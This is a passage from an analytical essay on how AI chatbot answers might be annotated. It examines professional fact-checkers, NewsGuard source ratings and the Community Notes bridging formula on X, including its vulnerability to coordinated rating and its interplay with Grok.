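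The IFCN has conflicts of interest. Poynter, which runs it, also owns PolitiFact, so one part of the institute accredits another. External assessors reduce this problem but don't remove it. Technology companies also supply some of the IFCN's money. Poynter (2018) disclosed that Google's News Initiative paid for the IFCN's online application system. Google and YouTube later financed a fund from which the IFCN makes grants to fact-checkers. If IFCN signatories annotated answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot and one of the most popular, Google would be helping to fund the organization that accredits them.

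### Meta's fact-checking programme

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016. The programme covered 10 countries by April 2018 (Poynter, 2018). By January 2025 Meta had 10 partners in the United States and similar arrangements in about 119 countries. *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) describes how the programme worked from the point of view of one of the original partners.

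Meta's systems collected posts that looked suspicious because of user reports, rapid spread or the way people were replying. Fact-checkers picked posts from this pool, investigated the claims and rated them. If they rated a post false or misleading, Meta added a warning with a link to the fact-checker's article, showed the post to fewer people and notified those who had shared it. Meta also used AI to find similar posts and attach the same fact-check to them. Users could appeal a rating or have it lifted by correcting the post.

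The fact-checkers wrote the context and gave the verdict, but Meta made most of the other decisions. It designed the labels, decided how far to reduce a post's reach, and exempted politicians, although fact-checkers wanted to treat them like anyone else. Amazeen (2024), in *The promise and pitfalls of fact-checking in 2022*, adds that Meta increasingly chose the claims, often because they were going viral rather than because they mattered politically. She warns that commercial interests may have been displacing democratic ones.

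On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its American fact-checking programme and have users write notes instead. He said that complex moderation systems make mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1 percent of posts would affect millions of people. He also said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created.

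The fact-checkers replied two days later in their open letter. They pointed out that they had never been able to remove a post, and that Meta's own staff decided how to label posts and limit their spread. Several fact-checkers had suggested less intrusive labels, but Meta had not acted on the suggestions. It had also given them little data on the programme's results, despite repeated requests.

The fact-checkers have the better argument about censorship. Meta could have kept the labels and stopped reducing the reach of flagged posts, which would have left only an annotation system. The charge of bias is harder to assess. A Meta survey published in 2021 found that 63 percent of people who had seen the warnings thought they were fair, but there could easily have been strong objections from one party's supporters despite that overall majority. Amazeen notes that American Republicans view fact-checkers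 much less favourably than Democrats do, so fact-checkers lack sociological legitimacy with a large part of the public, though this does not settle whether their verdicts were biased.

Meta also had a political reason to act. Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and he said the change was "probably" a response to his threats.

Many fact-checkers had come to depend on Meta's money. In an IFCN survey, organisations in the programme reported that Meta supplied, on average, about 45 percent of their revenue in 2024. By Ryan's count, more than 30 fact-checking projects stopped in 2025 and only 10 started. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Some losses had other causes. *The Washington Post*, for example, ended its Fact Checker column after the journalist who wrote it took a buyout.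 Still, Meta was able to end the American programme without showing that any verdict was wrong, and an AI company that hired outside annotators on similar terms could do the same.

The programme continues in other countries, but Meta wants to replace it in Latin America too. In September 2026 it said it was testing user-written notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step towards ending fact-checking partnerships there, but gave no date for the change. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, said notes were not an adequate replacement, partly because their writers often rely on fact-checkers' work.

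Early results from the United States support the board's concern. Meta says that notes there now label twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers did. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0 percent of them. The rate on X, which has used notes for longer, was 20.5 percent. Mantzarlis used to direct the IFCN and is not a neutral observer, but his findings are compatible with Meta's figure. Volunteers may be writing more notes than the professionals did while missing most of the claims professionals consider important, such as false statements about children's vaccines.

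### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

If fact-checkers often contradicted one another, there would be little reason to put any of their verdicts beside an AI answer. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. It covered 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, according to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*. Only 77 statements appeared in both. The two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of these and close ratings to another 22, so they at least roughly agreed on 92 percent. They agreed much less often on statements in the middle of the scale, with ratings such as Half True and Mostly False, than on obvious truths and outright falsehoods.

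An earlier version of the same research sounded far more pessimistic. Its abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017) quotes, reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and called this much too low for social science. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two checkers gave identical ratings to 64 percent of statements, and chance would have produced 25 percent agreement, kappa would be 0.39 / 0.75, or 0.52. Basic kappa treats all disagreements as equal, so True against Mostly True counts as much as True against False. That is a harsh standard for readers who mainly want to know whether to believe a statement, but the difference between True and Mostly True matters if a company turns the ratings into automatic warnings.

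Lee and colleagues used a larger sample of 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Of the Snopes claims, 749 had a match at PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521 of these, or 69.6 percent, and the researchers examined the other 228 by hand. Different rating scales explained 98 of the disagreements, differences in focus explained 59 (as with the pay rise), and timing explained 13 (as with DMX). In another 57, the claims were not really the same. The one real contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. The fact-checkers differed on whether "anyone" meant only immigrants.

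One contradiction in 749 is impressive, but the ratings would look less consistent to a reader than that figure suggests. Someone who saw False on one site and Mostly False on another would reasonably think the checkers disagreed. The ratings were identical in about three quarters of the pairs, excluding the 57 that made different claims.

Fact-checkers agree much less about what to check. Only about 6.5 percent of the claims in Lee and colleagues' study had a match at the other outlet. Some of this reflects differences in size and specialism. In Lim's sample, PolitiFact published over three times as many checks as the *Post*, so most of PolitiFact's checks could not have had a counterpart. The 77 shared statements were nearly a quarter of the *Post*'s total. Overlap also rises when outlets check the same person. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues,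 2023) found that the *Post* had covered 77.4 percent of the false or misleading statements by Trump that PolitiFact checked.

Fact-checkers often overlook less famous politicians altogether. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found that national outlets checked some high-profile state and local races in the 2022 American election but could not keep up with the size of the political system. Outlets also differ in how often they rate claims as true. Snopes rated 28.65 percent of its claims true or mostly true, against 10.95 percent at PolitiFact. An annotator that checked only suspicious AI answers could mislead people, because its published verdicts would make a chatbot look far less accurate than it was.

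### Can anyone check political claims objectively?

Some critics think fact-checking itself is unsound. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions about events that have not happened. They attribute these practices to a naive belief that political facts are unambiguous, so that a politician who interprets them differently must be lying.

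Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that the critics had drawn examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also offered a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement does not establish accuracy. Fact-checkers might agree because they all see the truth, or because they share politics.

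Uscinski is right that agreement cannot prove accuracy, and Lee and colleagues' result does not change that. But shared politics is a poor explanation for much of what fact-checkers agree on. In the week Meta ended its programme, PolitiFact debunked a viral picture of a lost child whom police had supposedly found in several states. A checker's party seems unlikely to affect that verdict. Bias is a more plausible explanation when a claim concerns causes or consequences, and checkers also tend to disagree more about such claims. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of three American checkers by Marietta, Barker and Bowser, who found agreement that climate change exists but disagreement about the national debt. Only one of the three checkers had examined the influence of racism.

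For AI answers, this suggests that professional checkers have a strong case for flagging an invented quotation or a wrong date, but a weaker one for rating a chatbot's statement that a tax cut will create jobs. A note on that statement would do better to give the main estimates and who disputes them.

### Two contested flags

In November 2021 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a company that ran some of the sites in Pfizer's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. A former regional director alleged that Ventavia had falsified data and been slow to follow up side effects. Facebook users who shared the article soon saw a warning that it was missing context. The warning linked to a fact-check by Lead Stories, one of Meta's American partners.

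Lead Stories found no factual error in the article. It argued that the allegations did not discredit the trial, because Ventavia had handled only about 1,000 of some 44,000 participants. That context was useful, since opponents of vaccination were sharing the article widely. But Lead Stories denied in its headline that the *BMJ* had revealed "disqualifying" flaws, which the journal had not claimed to do, and the web address contained the words "hoax alert". In an open letter to Zuckerberg that December, the *BMJ*'s editors called the check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible".

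Meta answered that fact-checkers were responsible for ratings. Lead Stories stood by its rating and said complaints about the wording of the warnings should go to Facebook. The *BMJ* could appeal only to Lead Stories, the organisation it was complaining about, and Lead Stories rejected the appeal.

Of the five decisions, the choice of what to examine was defensible here. The drafting was careless, and the display made matters worse by putting a warning on the article itself, when the problem lay mostly with people who exaggerated it. The most serious failure was in correction, because each organisation could say the other was responsible and neither had to give the *BMJ* an independent hearing. That is an accountability gap even if the label was fair, as Lead Stories thought it was. An AI company that bought its annotations from outside suppliers could easily leave a publisher in the same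 position, even if its chatbot had summarised the publisher's work correctly.

Facebook's handling of claims about the origin of COVID-19 went wrong in another way. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, it added the claim that the virus was man-made to a list of false claims it would remove. On 26 May it took the claim off the list, citing continuing investigations. President Biden announced the same day that American intelligence agencies would have 90 days to investigate the virus's origin further. Facebook's rule covered a man-made virus, not a natural one that escaped from a laboratory, but public debate often treated the two as the same.

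Facebook removed the posts under its own rule, so neither annotation nor the fact-checkers were directly at fault. But fact-checkers had made a similar mistake. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, Pants on Fire, to a virologist's claim that the virus was man-made. It withdrew the check in May 2021 and explained in an editor's note that an assertion by its expert sources was now more widely disputed. It kept an archived copy, so readers could see what it had said and why it had withdrawn the check. Facebook could not correct its error as openly because the posts were gone.

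Facebook failed at the third decision, whether context appears, because it deleted posts that it could have annotated. In February it could have added an accurate note saying that most virologists thought a man-made virus unlikely, and then revised the note in May. The reversal did not show that the virus was man-made. Both Facebook and PolitiFact had treated an open question as settled, and PolitiFact's scale had no rating for "we don't know yet".

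### Rating the publisher instead of the claim

A source rater avoids the problem of numbers by judging each publisher once instead of every claim. NewsGuard's analysts apply nine criteria, worth 100 points in total:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
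| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including possible conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site gets all the points for a criterion or none, so its score limits which criteria it could have met. TASS could only have earned its 15 points by disclosing its ownership and labelling its advertising, or by avoiding deceptive headlines and meeting one of the five-point criteria. Either way, it must have failed all four of the criteria that carry the most points.

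Oddly, under the same arithmetic, a site that repeatedly published falsehoods but met the other eight criteria would score 78. In practice it would probably also fail on responsible reporting, which would lower its score to 60, still just inside the range NewsGuard regards as credible. A reader who sees only the number cannot tell such a site from one that is merely bad at labelling advertisements and correcting mistakes, which is one reason to read the longer write-up behind the score.

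Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly with one another. They then combined the sets into a single rating for 11,520 sites. The high correlations are good evidence that raters rank publishers in roughly the same order, but they do not show that raters would set the same threshold for a warning. Uscinski's objection also applies here, since raters could agree because they share an outlook.

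Even a perfect rating of a publisher would be weak evidence about a particular claim. In 1998 *The Lancet*, among the most respected medical journals, published a paper suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and did not fully retract it until 2010. If a chatbot had cited the paper before then, a high rating would have appeared beside a false claim. A publisher's rating also can't show whether a chatbot has misreported a sound article. And a source rater would presumably have approved of the *BMJ* article that Lead Stories flagged. Source ratings are more useful for warning readers about publishers with a long record of falsehood than for reassuring them about a particular claim.

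### NewsGuard's business interests

NewsGuard has rated more than 36,000 sources and now has several commercial interests in the results. It sells its ratings, audits chatbots, and in June 2026 began selling its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which costs $6 a month. NewsGuard (2026) says the chatbot draws only on the about 12,000 sources that its journalists consider reliable.

NewsGuard gives half the revenue from its chatbot, NewsGuard AI, to the news publishers whose work the chatbot cites. Some publishers also become marketing partners, offering the chatbot to their readers and sometimes keeping half of what those readers pay. The first partners included *The Atlantic*, the libertarian magazine *Reason* and Snopes. A publisher's rating therefore affects whether it can earn money from NewsGuard, and NewsGuard has a financial reason to be lenient with a publisher that brings it subscribers.

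NewsGuard also has a conflict of interest in its audits, because it now competes with the chatbots it tests. When it launched its own chatbot, it said that the leading models spread false claims on controversial topics 35 percent of the time. Six weeks earlier, it had put the figure at 28.79 percent. The two figures may cover different months or different chatbots, but the launch announcement did not explain the difference, and NewsGuard gains from quoting the higher one because it sells a rival product.

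NewsGuard responds to doubts about its independence by saying that its criteria are public and apolitical, and that trained journalists apply them under several layers of review. It pays all the news publishers it cites, whether or not they are partners, and includes opinion sites from across the political spectrum. It has long maintained that publishers cannot pay for a better score, and it asks them for comment before publishing a poor one.

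These safeguards detect political bias better than commercial favouritism. A conservative site can check its write-up against the nine criteria and complain if a liberal site was not marked down for the same fault. To detect leniency towards partners, an outsider would need to compare publishers' scores before and after they became partners, and compare them with the scores of similar publishers that did not. Nobody has shown that NewsGuard's ratings have shifted in this way, so there is no case yet for calling it captured. The US Federal Trade Commission's action against the company concerns advertising. NewsGuard could make the comparison easy by marking its partners' scores and publishing a dated history of every rating.

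### What fact-checkers think of crowds and AI

Fact-checkers increasingly expect to share the work. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers between May and September 2025. All came from IFCN signatories, which together operated in 41 countries.

Many interviewees liked the principle of user-written notes, which one called "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Notes can cover local rumours that professionals never reach, and some fact-checkers monitor them for leads. Interviewees complained that notes appear too slowly, especially on divisive subjects, and that nobody knows who writes them or by what standards. One fact-checker in Southeast Asia rarely saw any notes. The interviewees were open-minded about AI systems that draft notes, partly because many already use AI to transcribe interviews and search for evidence. But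 they worried that these systems would invent sources or misread local politics, and they wanted a person to approve whatever gets published.

The fact-checkers interviewed said that notes should complement their work, not replace it, as people whose jobs are at stake might be expected to say. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how fact-checkers see their own role than of how well notes perform. The fact-checkers suggested that volunteers handle simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new, and that professionals take claims that are complex, contested or dangerous.

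Bozkurt and colleagues build on this by proposing that an AI system sort the claims and send each one to volunteers or professionals. If this were applied to AI answers, whoever ran the sorting system would have a great deal of power, because professionals would see only the answers that the system or the volunteers sent them. If the AI company ran it, fact-checkers would choose from a pool that the company had filled, much as they did at Meta.

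## Crowd notes that need agreement across political divides

Professional fact-checkers are few, and many readers distrust them. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, gives their job to volunteers and uses a formula to choose which notes to display. The formula favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with one another, an approach called bridging. X, then called Twitter, began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since launched their own versions.

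### From proposal to display

Contributors must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. A note usually explains in a sentence or two what a post gets wrong or leaves out, and links to a source. Its author stays anonymous. *The Making of Community Notes*, by the system's designers Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, reports that early contributors did not want their names on a correction to a post by the president.

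Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X recalculates the scores every hour. A note that passes stays hidden a little longer while more ratings come in, then appears under the post for everyone. Later ratings can remove it, but its status locks two weeks after the author wrote it.

### The formula

X's software predicts how each contributor will rate each note:

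predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. X does not ask contributors about their politics. Its software estimates every term from the ratings alone, choosing the values that best reproduce them. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoint scores with opposite signs, such as +0.7 and −0.7.

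Suppose that the overall average is 0.2 and that two raters with those viewpoints both have a leniency of 0. The formula treats a partisan note and a bridging note very differently:

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating from the rater at +0.7 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Predicted rating from the rater at −0.7 | −0.26 | 0.67 |
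| Result | Hidden | Shown |

The first rater likes the partisan note more than the bridging one, but the formula attributes nearly all of that enthusiasm to shared viewpoint. Whether a note is displayed depends only on the helpfulness term, which must reach 0.40.

That threshold still applies, but X has added other conditions. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note's viewpoint score must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and that its helpful ratings must outnumber the unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. Since November 2025, a second scoring model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte rebuilt the main model, only 59.2 percent of the notes X had published met both the helpfulness and viewpoint conditions. The rebuilt model was only a moderately good copy, but the second model probably published some of the notes that didn't meet both.

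### Why a majority cannot simply take over

Early in the pilot, a note passed if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful". If 900 contributors from one camp all rated a note helpful and 100 from the other camp all rated it unhelpful, it would have passed with 90 percent support.

Now suppose the larger camp is at +0.7 and the smaller at −0.7, with the same average and leniency as before. The software has to give the note a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of about 0.71 to predict a 1 from everyone in the first camp and a 0 from everyone in the second. The note fails both tests. The size of the camps doesn't affect this calculation, so recruiting another 9,000 supporters would not help, but persuading opponents would. If half of the smaller camp had called the note helpful, its helpfulness would be 0.55 and its viewpoint 0.36, and it would pass.

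The real calculation is stricter, because the software also penalises large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. By Laprevotte's calculation, the effect on a note's helpfulness is like adding about nine imaginary ratings that pull it towards zero:

helpfulness = average surplus × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

The surplus is the amount by which a rating exceeds what the other terms predict. A note with an average surplus of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while one with 0.6 needs 18. This prevents a handful of early enthusiasts from publishing a note, but a good note on an obscure post may never get enough ratings.

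Bridging protects the minority by giving each camp something close to a veto. But as with other forms of consensus, a true note stays hidden if one side rejects it.

The designers accept that some correct notes will not be shown. Coleman argues that there may be little point in showing a correct note that will not inform people, and that a note one side finds unfair could reduce trust in all the others. This argument is reasonable for committed partisans but weaker for undecided readers, who might learn from a note that partisans reject. The interviewer in *The Making of Community Notes* noticed that the most polarised notes tended to make general statements, such as that the 2020 election was decided fairly, whereas successful ones corrected a particular statistic or photograph. A reader who sees only the successful notes could conclude that nobody disputes a post's broader claim.

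The formula also accounts for only one divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X gives each contributor a single number for viewpoint because more numbers might pick up noise. In a country divided by both class and religion, a note might win support from rich and poor even though everyone who liked it belonged to the same religion.

### Trust, accuracy and spread

In 2024 Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans social media posts and marked the misleading ones with either a bare warning or a community note. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more, mainly because the notes explained what was wrong. Professional fact-checkers might therefore earn much of the same trust by putting an explanation on the post instead of a label. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, thinks that a crowdsourced correction can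 also have a legitimacy that professional fact-checking lacks. This is legitimacy in the sociological sense, and it may depend on readers continuing to believe that the crowd is in charge.

The notes that appear are mostly accurate, at least on subjects with settled facts. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and experiments in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a less favorable result, based on posts whose accuracy users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Notes appeared on 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6 percent of those it rated true. The two groups were about the same size, so roughly a fifth of the displayed notes were on posts that Grok rated true. Not all of these notes are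 false flags, since Grok makes mistakes and 37.4 percent of them added context or corrected a detail without disputing the post's main claim.

Notes also reduced reposts by an estimated 45 to 62 percent in the studies that Laprevotte summarises. Some of this evidence comes from comparing each noted post with a weighted mix of similar posts that had no note. This is better than comparing the same post before and after the note, because sharing slows over time anyway.

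Notes arrive late, on average 26 hours after the post. Historically, about 80 percent of a post's engagement had already happened by the time a note was visible. A note that halves the remaining engagement therefore reduces the post's total by only about a tenth. This may be why a study of the system's staggered launch found little overall reduction in engagement with misinformation.

Platforms have tried to reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. Meta notifies some users who commented on the post or reposted it. In July 2026 Elon Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive notes (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

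### Most notes never appear

X displayed 91,670 (10.7 percent) of the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 7.9 percent for all notes up to January 2025. Meta has reported 6 percent for its own system.

Baxter suggests that showing every proposed note would hardly be an improvement, but the low share of notes shown need not mean that most are bad. In the January 2025 data, contributors had rejected only 4.0 percent of notes, while 88.1 percent were still waiting with the status "needs more ratings". Laprevotte looked at 529,847 waiting notes that met every condition of the main model except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had, but few were likely to get them. Among the older notes in this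 group, 68.8 percent received no further ratings from established contributors after the third day. Many notes therefore stay hidden without any political camp objecting, because too few people looked at them.

As a result, most misleading posts carry no note. NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 percent of the false claims it examined about the American midterm elections of November 2026 (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Musk had shared several of the false posts. NewsGuard sells a competing kind of annotation, but Mantzarlis's comparison with AFP's fact-checks also found that most of the posts it covered had no note.

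X also never displays notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, however helpful people find them. These make up nearly a fifth of the 3.1 million notes in its public data. Wack and Warren think this is a serious gap. Among the questioned posts that Grok judged either true or false, 51.4 percent were true, so people doubt accurate posts about as often as false ones. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and raters called those notes helpful more often than they did the critical ones.

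The same rule would do more harm beside AI answers. If a user asks a chatbot whether a lump needs a doctor's attention and gets a correct "yes", a note confirming the answer might help a great deal. A system that allows only objections would show no note, so the user couldn't tell whether anyone had checked the answer.

### Blocking and promoting notes

The Columbia Journalism Review describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a story that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A note refuting the story gained "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The subscribers may not have caused this, since notes often lose their status as more ratings come in. But the journalists found at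 least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, because a blocker only has to create disagreement. Laprevotte estimates that under X's current system a single established account could suppress 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0 percent of their targets. Other simulations suggest that 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

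A coordinated group could still get a note of its choice promoted. Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's own team, studied whether such a group could make its accounts look like people who usually disagree, so that their agreement would count as bridging. Using X's historical data, they found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold. However, they tested only the main formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and holds notes back to gather more ratings, and the team has added new defences in response to the study. X deserves some credit for publishing its code and data, which lets outsiders look for such weaknesses, even though it also helps attackers.

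Defences against one kind of attack can make another easier. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are stronger, on eight separate measures, than those of at least five notes that X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Randomly chosen raters found them about as helpful as the notes that X had published but the rule would have left out. Under the rule, one account could suppress only 5.6 percent of the notes it targeted, but five accounts could promote 17.7 percent of theirs. Someone has to decide whether false flags or missed flags are worse, and on X the company does.

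X also gives contributors a reason to match their ratings to the outcome they expect. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that people who rate a note helpful may lose standing if it ends up with the status "not helpful". This discourages careless rating, but it penalises someone who supports an accurate note that most others dislike.

### Who controls the formula

As Meta tells users, it "does not decide what gets rated or written" when it comes to individual notes, but it makes most of the decisions around them. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company chooses which notes appear first in the raters' feed, counts contributors' ratings only after they have submitted ten, and exempts advertisements, which bring in most of its revenue. Its system also defines how much agreement a note needs.

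Under one safeguard in Laprevotte's rule, a note must still pass if it gets one more strongly negative rating. Without this safeguard, the rule would have added 139,019 notes instead of 35,945, and raters found those notes somewhat less helpful. A platform owner who wanted fewer corrections before an election could tighten a technical condition like this for everybody, without intervening on individual notes.

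Outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing a shift in decisions on X, because they can download the code and ratings and run the calculation themselves. That would help them meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires evidence of such a shift. They could not do this on the other large systems. Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared all four in *Beyond Community Notes* and found that Meta, TikTok and YouTube say they built theirs on X's formula but publish neither their code nor their data. Contributors to those three systems therefore have a say in each note but cannot check what the company does with their ratings.

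### Private answers and recurring claims

Community Notes works because thousands of people can see the same post. The median note that X displays has 57 ratings. An answer in a private chat has one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer. Others cannot rate it unless that reader shares it, and many people would not want to share a conversation about their debts or divorce. Meta does not allow notes on private posts or messages.

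Relying on the answers that users choose to share would skew which answers get notes. People tend to share answers that are funny or outrageous, or that embarrass a company they dislike, so contributors would write many notes about those and few about a plausible mistake in a tax calculation.

Notes, like fact-checks, would therefore have to attach to recurring claims. Contributors could rate the notes in public, and software would match them to private answers. This would make the slowness of notes less harmful, though it would help little with breaking news. A post gets most of its attention within hours, but people may ask a chatbot the same question about vaccines or pensions for years, so a note that takes a day to appear could still reach nearly everyone who needs it.

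As with fact-checks, the software could match the wrong claims. Suppose contributors approve a note saying that total crime in a city fell last year, although burglaries rose. A chatbot tells one user that crime rose, another that burglaries rose, and a third that many residents believe crime rose. The note corrects the first answer but would wrongly flag the second and third, even though the note itself is true. Meta has a similar problem with copies of posts, and asks contributors whether a note also belongs on each near-identical version. Contributors could not make that judgment about private answers without reading them.

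Whoever runs the matching software can therefore control which claims in AI answers get notes, a power that nobody has over notes on public posts. For example, the software could require almost identical wording before it attaches notes to claims that favour the mayor, but accept loose paraphrases of claims that favour the mayor's opponent. Users would then see far more corrections of claims that favour the opponent, and nobody could find out why by rerunning the formula on the public ratings.

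The AI company is the obvious candidate to match notes to answers because it already has the answers, but it also has the strongest interest in attaching too few. An outside body could do the matching only if it received the text of private conversations, or if the software ran on the user's own device. As a partial check, outsiders could ask the chatbot a published list of questions in many different wordings, record which notes appear, and compare how often the software attaches notes to claims favouring each side. This would reveal a crude bias in the matching, but not one confined to questions missing from the list.

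The company could also tell users about notes added after they have read an answer, as Meta does for posts. This would be valuable for medical or legal advice, but the company would have to keep the conversation and search it again later, which some users would reasonably refuse.

Bridging also needs raters who disagree. Wack and Warren cite earlier research showing that users who ask Grok to check facts lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity, a rival AI tool on X, lean Democratic. If each chatbot drew raters only from its own users, there might be few political opponents among them, and the formula might instead reward agreement across some other divide, such as enthusiasm for AI. A common pool of raters across several chatbots would be better, but competing companies would have to agree to share it.

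### Notes on Grok's public replies

Grok offers a partial test because it answers in public on X. A user who doubts a post can tag Grok and ask "is this true?", and in early 2026 the answer usually arrived within about a minute. Contributors can write notes on Grok's replies as they can on any other post, so neither privacy nor claim matching is an obstacle.

Even so, notes on Grok's replies appear to be very rare. Nobody seems to have published a count, but Wack and Warren's sample included 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, and only one displayed a note. Most of those replies were presumably written by people, but few people see Grok's replies either. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of Grok's exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views, too few to collect 57 ratings. An AI answer therefore needs a large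 audience, as well as being public, before a crowd can annotate it.

Grok's replies contain mistakes that notes could correct. In the research that Wack and Warren cite, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts, and an earlier version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker's verdict 57.9 percent of the time. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3 percent of the time, so the result reflects the difficulty of the posts as much as Grok's accuracy.

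Community notes affect Grok's answers more as sources it cites than as corrections attached to those answers. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users asked Grok about a video that supposedly showed damage to an airport in Tel Aviv. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok began citing a community note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic, but continued to say in other replies that the footage looked real. A note on a single widely seen post thus improved dozens of answers that would never have attracted notes of their own.

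The same dependence can spread errors. In October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC posted footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, and a contributor proposed a note saying that the video dated from 2017. The note was wrong and never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Bridging had worked as intended by keeping the false note off the post. But Grok still told users that the video was old and cited the draft note, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. It corrected itself two days later.

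Errors can also pass from AI answers into crowd notes. In May 2025 a contributor proposed a note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2025), that called a post "apparently false, as even grok says" and linked to Grok's reply as the source. If raters approve such notes and Grok then cites them, the notes and Grok will seem to confirm each other even though nobody has checked the facts.

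Grok may also be drawing volunteers away. In a study reported by Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok became available in X's threads, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could explain some of the gap. But if people ask Grok instead of rating notes, Grok will have fewer reliable notes to draw on, and a coordinated group will find it easier to outvote the remaining contributors.

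*Gaming Consensus* discloses that the Community Notes team also works for xAI, which makes Grok. Notes on Grok's replies are less independent than they look, because the company whose product they criticise runs the system that decides whether to show them. Outsiders could use X's open data to check whether notes about Grok are shown less often than similar notes about other accounts. xAI could prevent a repeat of the MSNBC mistake by keeping draft notes out of Grok's sources until contributors have approved them.

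## When AI systems write the notes

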